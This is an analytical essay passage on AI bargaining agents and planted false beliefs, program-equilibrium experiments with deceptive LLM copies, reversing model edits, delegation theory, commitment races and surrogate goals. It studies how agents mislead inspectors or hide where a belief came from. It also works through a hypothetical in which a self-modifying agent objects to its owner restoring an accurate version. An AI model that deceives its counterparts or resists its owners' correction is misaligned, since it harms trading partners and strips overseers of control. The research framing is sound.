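In price competition, a similar pair of beliefs would hurt customers. Heller and Winter describe two shops at opposite ends of a street. With accurate beliefs, both charge a price of 1 and earn 1/2. If each believes that the other charges 3 when it really charges 2, both charge 2 and earn 1. If one shop cut its price to 1.5, its rival would match the cut, and the first shop would earn only 0.75. Heller and Winter call this an improvement in welfare, but they count only the shops' profits, and customers pay twice as much. If two AI pricing agents had such beliefs, an investigator looking for an agreement might find only two sincere mistakes. Inspecting how the agents formed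 their beliefs could show whether their owners had arranged those mistakes.

The more optimistic shop earns less than its rival in the price game, but the more optimistic firm earns more in Cournot competition. Pessimism is an advantage in a less common class of games, where one player becomes more generous when the other does, while the other becomes less generous in response. Some contests between a favorite and an underdog work this way.

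The evidence from people is indirect. Heller and Winter cite experiments by Potters and Suetens (2009), in which people cooperated more in games where one player's generosity encourages the other's than in games where it leads the other to hold back. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern could have other causes, so the comparison doesn't show that false beliefs caused the cooperation.

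### AIs that change themselves to influence others

An AI that others can read may have a reason to change what goes on inside it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) give the example of Alice, who reads Bob's body language so well that she notices whenever he starts planning to deceive her. Bob's private thoughts affect how she treats him, which gives him an "incentive to think differently". They also note that a computer can log every internal state of a running AI, although people may not understand the log. In 2020, they found very little research on what happens when one player can see inside another.

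Bob could respond by giving up his plan, or he could come to believe something false that made him act as the plan required, without ever thinking about deception. Critch and Krueger don't discuss this second response, but their example allows it. The log they describe records what an AI does while it runs, so it would show Alice the belief but not the training that produced it. If she could also see the training, Bob would gain less from false beliefs meant to persuade her, but he could still gain from those that committed him to a course of action.

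Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's, that changes its goals instead of its beliefs. Its utility function describes how much it values each outcome. They argue that in most cases an AGI would change its goals only if it expected a better result by the standards of its old goals, it cared how others treated it, and others could see at least part of the change.

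In their example, an AI promises someone a reward for treating it well. Once the person has done so, giving the reward would bring the AI nothing, so the person expects it to break the promise and treats it badly from the start. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, the person can trust it, and the AI achieves even its old goals better. They also quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested that an AI might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and then revealing that desire.

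In another example, two agents get nothing unless they agree on how to split $100. An agent that would find any share below $80 unbearable will probably get $80. Two such agents will get nothing, like the two stubborn firms in Cournot competition.

The AI before the change is much like the owner in Heller and Winter's two-stage game, and the AI after it is like the agent. The plan depends on others knowing about the change, so the AI has no reason to hide that it made the change on purpose. Miller and colleagues expect the AI to make its goals easier to read, perhaps by showing its code or by letting a program inspect it and report only its goals. They add that others who know an AI could make itself honest may treat its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

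According to the paper, other agents would be suspicious, because an AI would do better by pretending to change than by really changing. The AI might also arrange in advance for its old goals to return. Others would therefore want evidence that the change was real and would last, and a record of how it came about could supply some of that evidence. The paper offers arguments and examples but no experiments.

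A changed goal has one advantage over a false belief as a commitment, since evidence can't refute a goal. An agent that simply refuses to sell for less than $10,000 is harder to persuade than one that wrongly believes it can get $10,000 elsewhere, because a buyer could disprove the belief by calling a dealer. But a buyer may resent a false belief less than plain stubbornness, at least until an inspection shows that someone planted the belief.

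### Programs that read each other

Economists and computer scientists have studied an exact form of this transparency, in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

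Programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by making each player's move depend on what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only with programs that work exactly as it does. Both then cooperate. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the two programs no longer match, so the opponent defects too. Beliefs about the opponent's move, including mistaken ones, can't create this dependence, so they can't produce this cooperation.

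Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play such games. They first gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time after the researchers replaced nearly all the meaningful names in the code with random strings. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

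Copies of the model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each copy first described its strategy in words and then turned it into code. The programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting colored coins, and the copies then revised their programs. They repeated this cycle ten times. Before each revision, a copy could read its opponent's previous program and the record of earlier play. The programs could read each other's current code as they ran.

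Some copies had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponents where it helped. The deceptive copies didn't substantially outperform their opponents, although they and the plain score-maximizers moderately exploited the cooperative ones. Programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later, when the copies could adapt to what they had seen. In a simulation where successful types spread, plain score-maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable.

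The players in this experiment could not see how their opponents had formed their strategies. They had a record of their opponents' earlier play, but their prompts included nothing about an opponent's instructions or training. The strategy descriptions would have served as a simple record of how the strategies were formed, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not show them to the players. GPT-4o, which classified the strategies for the researchers, did see them. The deceptive copies had been instructed to describe their trick in the plan and keep it out of the code.

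These programs don't have beliefs, so the experiment tested commitment without sincerely held false beliefs. A program that misleads its reader is closer to bluffing. The experiment also assumed that players could read each other's code perfectly, which nobody can yet do with a language model's weights.

One neural network can't usefully read the millions of numbers that make up another, so Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had agents express their strategies as code. A language model then rewrites one agent's program to suit the other's, using the scores from trial games and tests of whether the program runs. They report that this solved several simple coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering game on a grid. As they describe the method, the language model learns what the opponent's program does but isn't told how the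 opponent came to have it.

The theory of such programs has the same gap. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), programs can search for proofs about how an opponent will play or whether its code matches a particular program, but not about who wrote that code or why.

Researchers could fill the gap by repeating Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment and showing half the players their opponents' written plans. If commitment works as Heller and Winter describe, the plans should make little difference when the code is short and clear, since the code already determines what the opponent will do. They should matter more when the code is misleading, or when a player has to guess how its opponent will rewrite the program for the next round.

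## Whether a planted belief can be undone

The van agent's false belief earns the firm an extra $1,000 only if it lasts until the sale, so a buyer whose $9,500 offer the agent refuses has a reason to try to end it. Evidence might correct the belief, the buyer might show the agent how someone planted it, or the owner might restore an earlier version of the agent.

### Evidence against the belief

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that someone else would pay $10,000, and otherwise expects the dealer's $8,000, so it values its alternative at $9,980. The buyer then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if no such offer exists. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence should fall to about 91% and the value of its alternative to about $9,820, so it should still refuse $9,500. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower its confidence to about 50% and the value to about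 $9,000, so it should then sell.

The record of how the belief was formed can make evidence like this more effective. An agent that learned from 1,000 invented reports may treat them as 1,000 separate sales. If the record shows that one language model wrote them all from a single description, they count as one source at most, and the buyer has much less to outweigh.

Language models may not revise their beliefs so neatly. Most beliefs planted with synthetic documents survived four turns of debate. Earlier work cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often a claim appears or how trustworthy its source looks, so a lasting correction might take many documents. The present buyer needs the correction to last for only one conversation. But an argument during a sale normally leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent would meet the next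 buyer with its old belief unless it had saved the correction to its memory.

### Showing the agent how its belief was made

The buyer could also show the agent its own training record. If the agent accepts that someone invented the reports, it should rely on whatever else it knows about the market. If it then estimates a 30% chance of the $10,000 offer, the alternative is worth $8,600 and the agent should take $9,500.

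Slocum and colleagues warned their trained models about false finetuning but gave no evidence, and the warning barely changed the models' beliefs. A seller's agent has good reason to distrust such a claim from a buyer, because every buyer gains if the agent lowers its expectations. If an agent dropped any belief that it was told came from false training, it would lose accurate beliefs as easily as false ones. A signed training record that the agent could check would help it tell a true accusation from a bargaining trick. Researchers could test this by showing finetuned models their real training documents in some cases and forged ones in others.

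A firm can also train an agent not to reveal where a belief came from. One experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* rewarded a model only when it acted on a false claim in its instructions without naming the instructions as its source. The model then cited the instructions less often, even on kinds of questions it had not trained on. The researchers warn that training against their own test makes the test harder to trust. Asking such an agent where its belief came from would tell a buyer little, so the buyer would need outside records.

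### Reversing an edit

If argument fails, someone with access to the agent's weights may be able to change them back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to do this without the original weights or any information about the edit. They mainly studied rank-one edits, which change a single weight matrix W:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u and v are two lists of numbers. Multiplying each number in u by each number in v gives the change to every entry in the matrix, so the change is simple even when the matrix is large.

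To trace an edit, the researchers inserted an edited matrix into a model and trained the model's unedited parts to name the planted answer. They trained on 600 edited matrices. Accuracy on new edits of the same kinds ranged from about 88% to over 99%, depending on the model and editing method.

To reverse an edit, researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from strongest to weakest. They expected the edit to show up mostly in the strongest pieces, because it has to override what the model learned before, so they deleted the strongest few. One edit had made GPT2-XL place the Greek army's headquarters in Glasgow. After the deletion, the model answered Athens again.

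Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, tried to recover a model's original answers without changing its edited weights. Their method, MEMENTO, puts a prefix of 16 trainable vectors before a question, where the model would normally read words. They trained one prefix on 1,000 edited facts. Training rewarded it for making the original answer likely, making that answer more likely than the planted one, and matching the output of the model before editing. It also penalized the prefix for changing the model's behavior on unrelated text. They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts. They counted a fact as recovered if the model's top prediction matched its prediction before the edit. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix recovered 80.07% of them.

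In the table, Youssef and colleagues' results are for one editing method, ROME, at the best setting for each model. Baser and colleagues' results are ranges across five other methods.

| Model | Original answer restored by deleting pieces (Youssef and colleagues) | Planted answer remained after deletion (Youssef and colleagues) | Original answer restored by prefix (Baser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
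| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% | 72–80% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% | 74–82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 78–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% | Not tested |

Removing a planted answer doesn't always bring back the old one. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed its answer to Venezuela, and reversing the edit changed it to Mexico. The best number of pieces to delete also varied between models. Deleting only the strongest piece restored 87% of the original answers in GPT2-XL but 5% in Llama 3. An inspector who didn't know any of the original answers would struggle to choose the right number.

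MEMENTO needs the original answers and the unedited model's output during training. A firm's formation record could supply both, but a buyer with only the edited agent would have neither. Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat once someone had found it. It recovered 49.0% of the facts.

The researchers caution that recovering an old answer does not establish that the old knowledge stayed intact in any particular internal representation. The prefix reduced the measured effect of the edit inside the models by 64% to 87%, but the reduction was about as large for facts the prefix failed to recover, so the reduction alone can't explain the successes. The prefix also raised unedited models' average recall of facts from 35.8% to 55.1%, so some of the recovery may come from better recall in general. Restoring an old mistake also counts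 as a success, because the target is whatever the model said before the edit.

### Deeper training and saved copies

Both studies reversed direct edits, which Slocum and colleagues found poor at producing coherent beliefs. A firm that wanted its agent to hold out for $10,000 would do better to finetune it on synthetic documents, which may spread the change across many of the model's weights. Neither study tested its method on a belief planted this way, so the 80% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply.

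Deeper training can also do other damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models finetuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Correcting only that claim might not undo the damage.

A firm that saved a copy of the weights before the false training can avoid these difficulties by loading it, which restores the earlier agent without anyone having to find where the belief is stored. This has few drawbacks. The main one is losing anything useful the agent learned afterward, such as this month's genuine prices. If the firm also kept its data files, it could retrain from the checkpoint without the invented reports. For direct edits, *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a more precise tool that shrinks chosen parts of the strongest pieces to undo some edits while preserving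 others.

A firm that publishes its training record to prove its commitment could undermine that commitment. If the record lists a checkpoint from before the false training, buyers can see that the firm could restore it and remove the belief at any time. The firm could delete the checkpoint, but it would struggle to prove that no other copy exists.

### The owner's power to change the terms

Economists have studied the same weakness in strategic delegation, where a principal gains an advantage by sending an agent with instructions that the principal would not follow in person. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain it with a small bargaining game that can be described as a sale. A buyer offers a low or a high price, and the seller accepts or rejects it. If the seller rejects it, both get nothing. If the seller accepts, the low price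 gives the buyer 2 and the seller 1, and the high price gives the buyer 1 and the seller 2.

A seller who bargains in person will accept either price, since each is better than nothing. The buyer knows this and offers the low one.

Suppose the seller sends an agent, under a contract that pays the agent only for rejecting the low price or accepting the high one. If the buyer sees the contract and nobody can change it, the buyer knows the agent would reject a low offer, which would earn the buyer nothing. So the buyer offers the high price, and the seller gets 2, minus the agent's fee.

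If the seller and agent can rewrite the contract after the offer, the advantage disappears. Under the old contract the agent would reject a low offer, but accepting it would bring in 1 for the seller and agent to share, so both gain by changing the terms. The buyer can foresee this and makes a low offer, so the price is low again.

The commitment can still hold if the seller can't see what the buyer offered. Suppose the agent collects the proceeds and owes the seller 2 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it rejects one. The agent would lose 1 by accepting a low offer and 0.5 by rejecting it, so it rejects. It would break even by accepting a high offer, so it accepts.

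An agent with a low offer might ask to pay the seller only 0.8 for accepting. Both would gain, because the seller would get 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the agent would make 0.2 instead of losing 0.5. But an agent with a high offer could make the same request and keep 1.2. The seller assumes that the offer was high and refuses, so the buyer has to offer the high price. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives the everyday example of a seller who learns whether an agent has sold an item but not the exact price. The commitment fails in a second example, where the agent can propose terms that the principal would accept whatever the other side had done.

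A van firm that keeps a checkpoint of its accurate agent is like a seller who can rewrite the contract. If the buyer makes a final offer of $9,500, the firm earns $1,500 more by restoring that agent and accepting than by selling to the dealer. A buyer who expects the firm to do this has no reason to pay $11,000. The firm might be protected if its owner never learned about the offer, but the buyer could email the owner.

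A sincere false belief has one advantage over a contract. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's game, the agent asks for new terms because it knows that rejecting a low offer wastes money. The van agent thinks it is right to refuse $9,500, so it has no reason to call the owner.

An owner could also change the agent in secret. In the Cournot example, Firm A earned 1/8 from its false belief because Firm B cut its output to 1/4. If Firm A then secretly restored an accurate agent, that agent would produce 3/8 and earn 9/64, which is more than 1/8. Firm B should expect this and give little weight to the belief it inspected.

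Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, trace the general argument to the economist Katz, who held that secret renegotiation removes most of the strategic effect of delegation. They reply that the effect can survive in full if secret payments to the agent cost the principal even slightly more per dollar than open ones. A small fixed cost would preserve much less of the effect. Restoring a checkpoint looks more like a small fixed cost, since it takes the same effort whatever the sale is worth, so their reply does little to help the van firm.

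It also matters when a planted belief can be undone. According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, a study of Cournot competition, contracts keep their strategic value if the parties can renegotiate them only before they become common knowledge. A buyer should therefore check that the agent making the deal is the version it inspected, in case its beliefs were changed afterward, perhaps by comparing hashes of the weights.

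### Whether the agent would want to be accurate again

An agent that can modify itself might remove the false belief or resist anyone who tried to. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine when such an agent would keep its present goals. In their model, an action can affect the world and also replace the agent's utility function or its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

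"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three agent designs. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if modifying itself would not affect its behavior. A "realistic" agent predicts how it would behave after a change and judges the results by its present goals.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug it could use to give itself the maximum score forever. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops caring about chess. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may harm itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that changing its goal would make it play worse chess, so it keeps the goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only changes that keep its actions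 equally good by its original goals. They note the drawback that such an agent would also resist designers who wanted to correct a badly chosen goal.

Their model lets an agent change its policy or its goals but not its beliefs, so applying the result to the van agent extends it beyond the model. Suppose the van agent is realistic and its goal is to maximize the firm's earnings. If the owner asks whether to restore the accurate version, the agent predicts that this version would accept $9,500. According to the agent's current belief, accepting that would lose the firm $500, so it objects, much as the chess agent objects to a new goal.

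The comparison weakens once the agent has doubts, because a false belief can make the van agent fail by its own standards. Suppose it is 80% sure of the $10,000 offer and otherwise expects $8,000. Refusing $9,500 then yields $9,600 on average. If it can check by phone while the $9,500 stays open, it will refuse only when the better offer is real. This raises the average to 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 9,500 = $9,900, so the call is worth $300 to it. An agent with an unshakable belief would have no reason to call, because at 100% certainty the call is worth nothing.

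Everitt and colleagues also assume that what an agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. This rules out buyers who inspect the agent and change their offers in response, as they do when a belief works as a commitment. An accurate agent facing such buyers might earn more by planting the false belief in itself, and the theorem does not show that it would protect its accuracy. It might even schedule its accurate version to return the day after the sale, though a buyer who found that schedule in the formation record could wait until that day to make an offer.

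## Refusing to reward a distortion made for gain

A buyer who can't talk the van agent out of its belief, or get the owner to restore an earlier version, can still decline to pay more because of that belief. *Refusal* is a policy of not adapting to a distortion made for gain, even when adapting would bring a better result at that moment. A buyer hardly needs this policy on the persuasion route, because paying less is its best reply once it learns about the invented reports. On the commitment route, treating the agent differently because of its history leaves the buyer worse off at that moment.

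### The price of refusing

In the Cournot example, Firm A's planted belief leads it to make 1/2, and Firm B does best to cut its own output to 1/4. If Firm B sees how the belief arose and keeps making 1/3, as it would against an accurate rival, it earns 1/18 instead of 1/16, a loss of 1/144. Firm A loses six times as much, earning 1/12 instead of 1/8. This is less than the 1/9 it would have earned with an accurate agent.

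Firm B doesn't have to do this every time. If it refuses with probability q, Firm A earns on average

(1 − q) × 1/8 + q × 1/12 = 1/8 − q/24

This falls below 1/9 once q exceeds 1/3. More generally, if a distortion gains G when the other side adapts and loses L when it refuses, both measured against having accurate beliefs, it stops being worthwhile once q exceeds G / (G + L). In the van sale, the false belief gains the firm $1,000 from a buyer who adapts. If the buyer walks away, the firm gets the dealer's $8,000 instead of $10,000, a loss of $2,000. The threshold happens to be 1/3 again.

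Any other loss the belief causes lowers the threshold. Suppose half of all buyers value the van at only $9,000, so the agent's stubbornness loses the firm $500 with each of them. The belief is then unprofitable if the keen buyers refuse more than one time in six.

Firm B can also choose how severely to retaliate. The table lists Firm B's possible replies to an output of 1/2, how often it would have to use each one to cancel Firm A's gain, and what that would cost Firm B on average per meeting with a distorted rival.

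| Firm B's output | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | How often Firm B must do this | Average cost to Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (adapting) | 1/8 | 1/16 | – | 0 |
| 5/18 | 1/9 | 5/81 | Every time | 1/1,296 |
| 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/18 | One time in three | 1/432 |
| 1/2 (flooding the market) | 0 | 0 | One time in nine | 1/144 |

Firm B's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best reply, so it loses less by refusing mildly every time than by refusing harshly now and then. A buyer who can only take the van or leave it can't refuse mildly, so the buyer has to refuse some of the time.

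### Why refusal needs a commitment

Once Firm A's agent has its false belief, refusing to reward the distortion costs Firm B 1/144 and gains it nothing in that round. The agent won't learn from the refusal, because its belief doesn't respond to evidence. Only the owner can respond, and the owner has already made its choice. An owner who expects Firm B to do whatever is most profitable then will therefore plant the belief anyway.

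Firm B has a better reason to refuse if it expects to meet other rivals. Against an accurate rival it earns 1/9 instead of 1/16, a gain of 7/144. One refusal costs 1/144, so refusing is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the next rival is accurate by more than 1/7. This works only if the next owner hears about the refusal. A family buying one van would gain little from a reputation for refusing, but a company that buys hundreds might publish its refusals.

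Firm B could also bind itself by giving its own agent the fixed belief that its rival produces 1/3. But that agent would lose the same 1/144 in profit when its rival's high output came from an honest mistake. An agent that reads the formation record could refuse only when refusing might discourage someone.

Firm A's owner wouldn't have planted the belief if it knew that Firm B never looked inside rival agents, because the belief helps Firm A only if Firm B adapts to it. Current-state inspection creates an opportunity for this kind of distortion, at least when the inspector adapts to whatever it finds. An inspector may therefore do better to decide before it looks that it will refuse to adapt to such distortions.

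### Commitment races

Agents can gain an advantage by committing themselves before looking at the other side, which can lead to what people who study AI bargaining call a commitment race. It arises between agents that choose only by future consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and it will give in to any threat it finds credible. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other driver sees it. Which commitment the other side knows about when it chooses matters more than which was made first.

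Each side therefore has a reason to bind itself early, before it has thought carefully or learned what the other side is doing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's, so that together they demand 120%.

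An AI might try to avoid a conflict with a rival by promising to withdraw its demand if their demands are incompatible. But a rival that knew about the promise could demand as much as it liked, so each AI may prefer a demand it can't withdraw. The same conflict occurs in the Cournot market when both owners plant the false belief, and neither firm earns anything.

A policy of refusal doesn't end the race to commit, because it is also a commitment that each side would like the other to learn about first. Two AIs might each resolve to punish bullying, but one might count any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair division, and they can give different answers, so each AI may see the other as the bully and end up in a damaging fight that neither wanted.

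Writers disagree about how serious the problem is. Some think sufficiently rational agents wouldn't give in to a commitment made to exploit them, so nobody would gain by racing to commit first. Others have worked on the problem for years without finding a general solution, and worry that early AI systems might bind themselves badly before they were wise enough to see the danger. People face similar incentives and mostly get along, helped by reputations, norms and governments. But a person can't easily make an unbreakable commitment on a whim, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code.

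### Giving in just often enough

One proposal for escaping the race is to accept unfair demands rarely enough that making them is unprofitable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. If the second player considers $5 a fair share and the first demands $6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. In general, if f is the fair share and d is a larger demand, the chance of acceptance stays just under f / d, and the first player does best to ask for f. Committing early to demand $6 doesn't help, since the demand still earns less than $5 on average.

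The rule gives the same answer as before in the van sale. An accurate agent gains the firm $2,000 over the dealer's price, and the mistaken one tries to gain $3,000, so the buyer should accept slightly less than 2/3 of the time.

When the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, this policy does less damage than always refusing. If the first player sincerely thinks it is fair to keep $6, a responder who never accepts less than $5 will never make a deal with them. Under the probabilistic rule, they make a deal about five times in six.

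The rule requires an idea of what is fair. The Cournot market supplies one, because two accurate firms are in identical positions and earn the same. The van example assumes that deals settle halfway. In a real negotiation over many terms, the two sides might disagree widely about what is fair, and the rule could then waste almost as much as never giving in. A responder who revised its idea of fairness after many failed deals would lose less, but its counterparts would learn to hold out until it did.

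A second objection is that the rule can deter only counterparts that are able to notice that unfair demands don't pay and stop making them. A counterpart that has already bound itself to demand $6 can't stop, so a responder who turns down the remaining $4 one time in six loses about $0.67 on average without changing the demand. Binding itself may also have been reasonable for that counterpart, since it may have expected to meet mostly responders who give in. Whether the policy pays therefore depends on how many counterparts can still change their demands, and an agent may have to choose its policy before it knows this.

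The person making the threat may also have reasons to carry it out that one refusal wouldn't change. Someone who refused, with a carefully chosen probability, to pay taxes wouldn't change tax policy, because the government would enforce the law anyway to discourage everyone else. An agent with a rule against exploitation also needs some way to recognize it, and a clever opponent could look for demands the agent wouldn't recognize. If a buyer refused only when the record contained invented reports, a firm might look for another way to make its agent stubborn. The buyer could treat any sign that the firm had searched for such a gap as exploitation too, but it would first have to find that sign.

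Supporters of the rule have stated it clearly for simple games. Nobody seems to have turned it into a general decision theory, even informally, and some who have tried doubt that a simple one exists.

### Whether intent is the right test

Refusing to reward a distortion reduces the gain from producing it. This can discourage any process that responds to gain, including one that nobody planned, so an inspector has reason to refuse more than just the distortions someone planted on purpose.

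Suppose the van firm trains many versions of its agent and copies the most profitable ones. If keen buyers always adapt, versions that overrate their alternatives bring in $11,000 and accurate ones $10,000, so the firm copies the mistaken ones. If those buyers refuse to adapt 40% of the time, the mistaken versions average 0.6 × 11,000 + 0.4 × 8,000 = $9,800, so the firm copies the accurate ones instead. Nobody at the firm has to know that buyers are refusing or that any agents had false beliefs.

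A rule based on intent would also favor firms that stay ignorant on purpose. A firm that planted the belief would face refusals, while one that let selection produce the same belief and avoided examining the winners could collect the full $11,000.

Honest error is different, because an agent that learned from last year's prices doesn't hold its belief for profit. If the buyer walks away, the buyer loses its $1,000 gain from the deal and the firm loses too, but next year's agents will make honest mistakes about as often as before.

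A firm can also profit from an error it didn't plant by choosing not to fix it. Suppose the firm suspects prices have fallen and could update its agent's data for $200. If buyers adapt to every unplanned mistake, the firm saves $200 and gains $1,000 by leaving the old data alone. But it would soon fix a mistake that made its agent sell too cheaply. Across many firms, the errors that survived would tend to favor sellers, even though nobody had planted them. If buyers refused to adapt to mistakes that a firm could have found cheaply, firms would have a reason to look for them.

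Scoring rules that reward guessing are a harder case. The overconfidence they produce depends on test scores, which buyers don't control. Buyers' refusal would reduce that overconfidence only if the firm noticed that its overconfident agents were losing sales and changed the test.

A better test than intent is therefore whether such distortions would become rarer if they were less profitable. Intent is good evidence that they would, since an owner who planted a belief to get a higher price would presumably stop if the belief no longer raised it. But the profit test is often easier to apply, because the training files may be enough to show that the firm chose its agents by sale price. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame.

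### How people react to where an offer came from

People already refuse some offers because of how they came about. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject low ones. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found that responders reject identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. An offer of $2 out of $10 might seem mean if the proposer could have offered $5, and less so if the only alternative was $0. They conclude that a dislike of unequal results can't fully explain the rejections, because the result is the same in each case.

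People also accept low offers more readily when a random device produced them than when a person chose them. In 1995, Sally Blount studied how people's preferences change with what they think caused an outcome. In a related experiment, people found a lottery with fair odds but an unequal result roughly as acceptable as a fair split.

These results fit the payoff test, since rejecting a random device's offer won't make its next one better. But the responders may not be thinking about deterrence. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, proposes that people become angry when others show themselves to be less than minimally altruistic. His model can explain these results, and also the surprisingly large number of people who offer an even split. A low offer from a random device isn't evidence of anyone's lack of altruism, so on this account it shouldn't provoke the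 same anger.

Anger could also solve the problem that refusing an offer loses the responder money once the offer has been made. An angry responder gives up $2 to punish the proposer, and a proposer who expects this has a reason to be fair. If responders reject a $2 offer more than 3/8 of the time, a proposer who tries to keep $8 earns less on average than the $5 from an accepted even split. Buying software would lack this deterrent unless its designers gave it a rule with the same effect.

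Even widespread anger may not deter low offers. A proposer who can keep $9 and faces rejection 40% of the time still averages $5.40, so someone with enough bargaining power may prefer to risk retaliation. The experiments also differ from the van sale. In the laboratory, the person who makes a low offer gains from it, whereas the van agent is sincere and only its owner has done anything to be angry about. The results therefore don't establish whether people would reject the agent's price to punish the owner.

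### Goals installed to absorb threats

An inspector has less reason to refuse to reward a strategic change to an AI if the change leaves the inspector no worse off. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann imagines Alice, who cares above all about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. Alice changes herself so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

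Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 post. A surrogate goal is a goal rather than a false belief, but an owner could get much the same effect by training an AI to believe, wrongly, that the sphere would do the owner terrible harm.

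In this case Bob is the inspector, who looks at what Alice cares about and decides how to treat her. Baumann argues that her new goal should leave threats about as attractive to Bob as before. If Alice instead resolved never to give in, Bob would be worse off and might punish her to discourage others from doing the same. He would have to target her life with that punishment, because her life is what she cares about when deciding whether to change. Baumann adds that making threats more attractive would also be a mistake, because it would help people like Bob gain resources.

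A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with Alice's ordinary life. A platinum sphere of one exact size almost never turns up by accident, so she can normally ignore it. She could also arrange to care about the sphere only if someone makes it as a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

Bob also has to believe that she cares about platinum spheres. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a conflict between these two requirements. People mostly infer what others value by watching what they do. Alice often takes steps to avoid death, so Bob can see that she values her life. If she never does anything about the spheres, he has no such evidence and will probably threaten her life instead. She could spend money on preventing spheres to convince him, but then the new goal would interfere with her old ones.

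Baumann suggests that designers might avoid the conflict by building AI systems whose goals everyone can see. A record of how the goal was formed would also help, by showing that the developer installed it and meant it to last. Alice gains when Bob learns exactly what she did and why, unlike a firm that hopes its agent's false belief will persuade a buyer.

Bob may also know things that Alice doesn't. If he has an easy way of hurting her and no source of platinum, he will still threaten her life. She could allow for this by making threats against the sphere more attractive, but then she would expect to lose more money to people like Bob.

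### What changes once everyone has a surrogate goal

Critics object that surrogate goals change the bargaining they are supposed to leave unchanged. In one published example, a caravan with $10 worth of goods faces armed bandits. The caravan promises to treat toy guns exactly as it treats real ones, and most bandits switch to toy guns. After $1 for food, the caravan's payoffs are as follows.

| | Toy guns | Real guns |
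|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 4 | 3 |
| Caravan resists | 9 | −2 |

If a fraction e of bandits still carry real guns, resisting earns 9 − 11e on average and giving in earns 4 − e. Resisting is better whenever fewer than half of the bandits have real guns. The merchant therefore has a reason to send out caravans that always resist, and the bandits then have a reason to go back to real guns.

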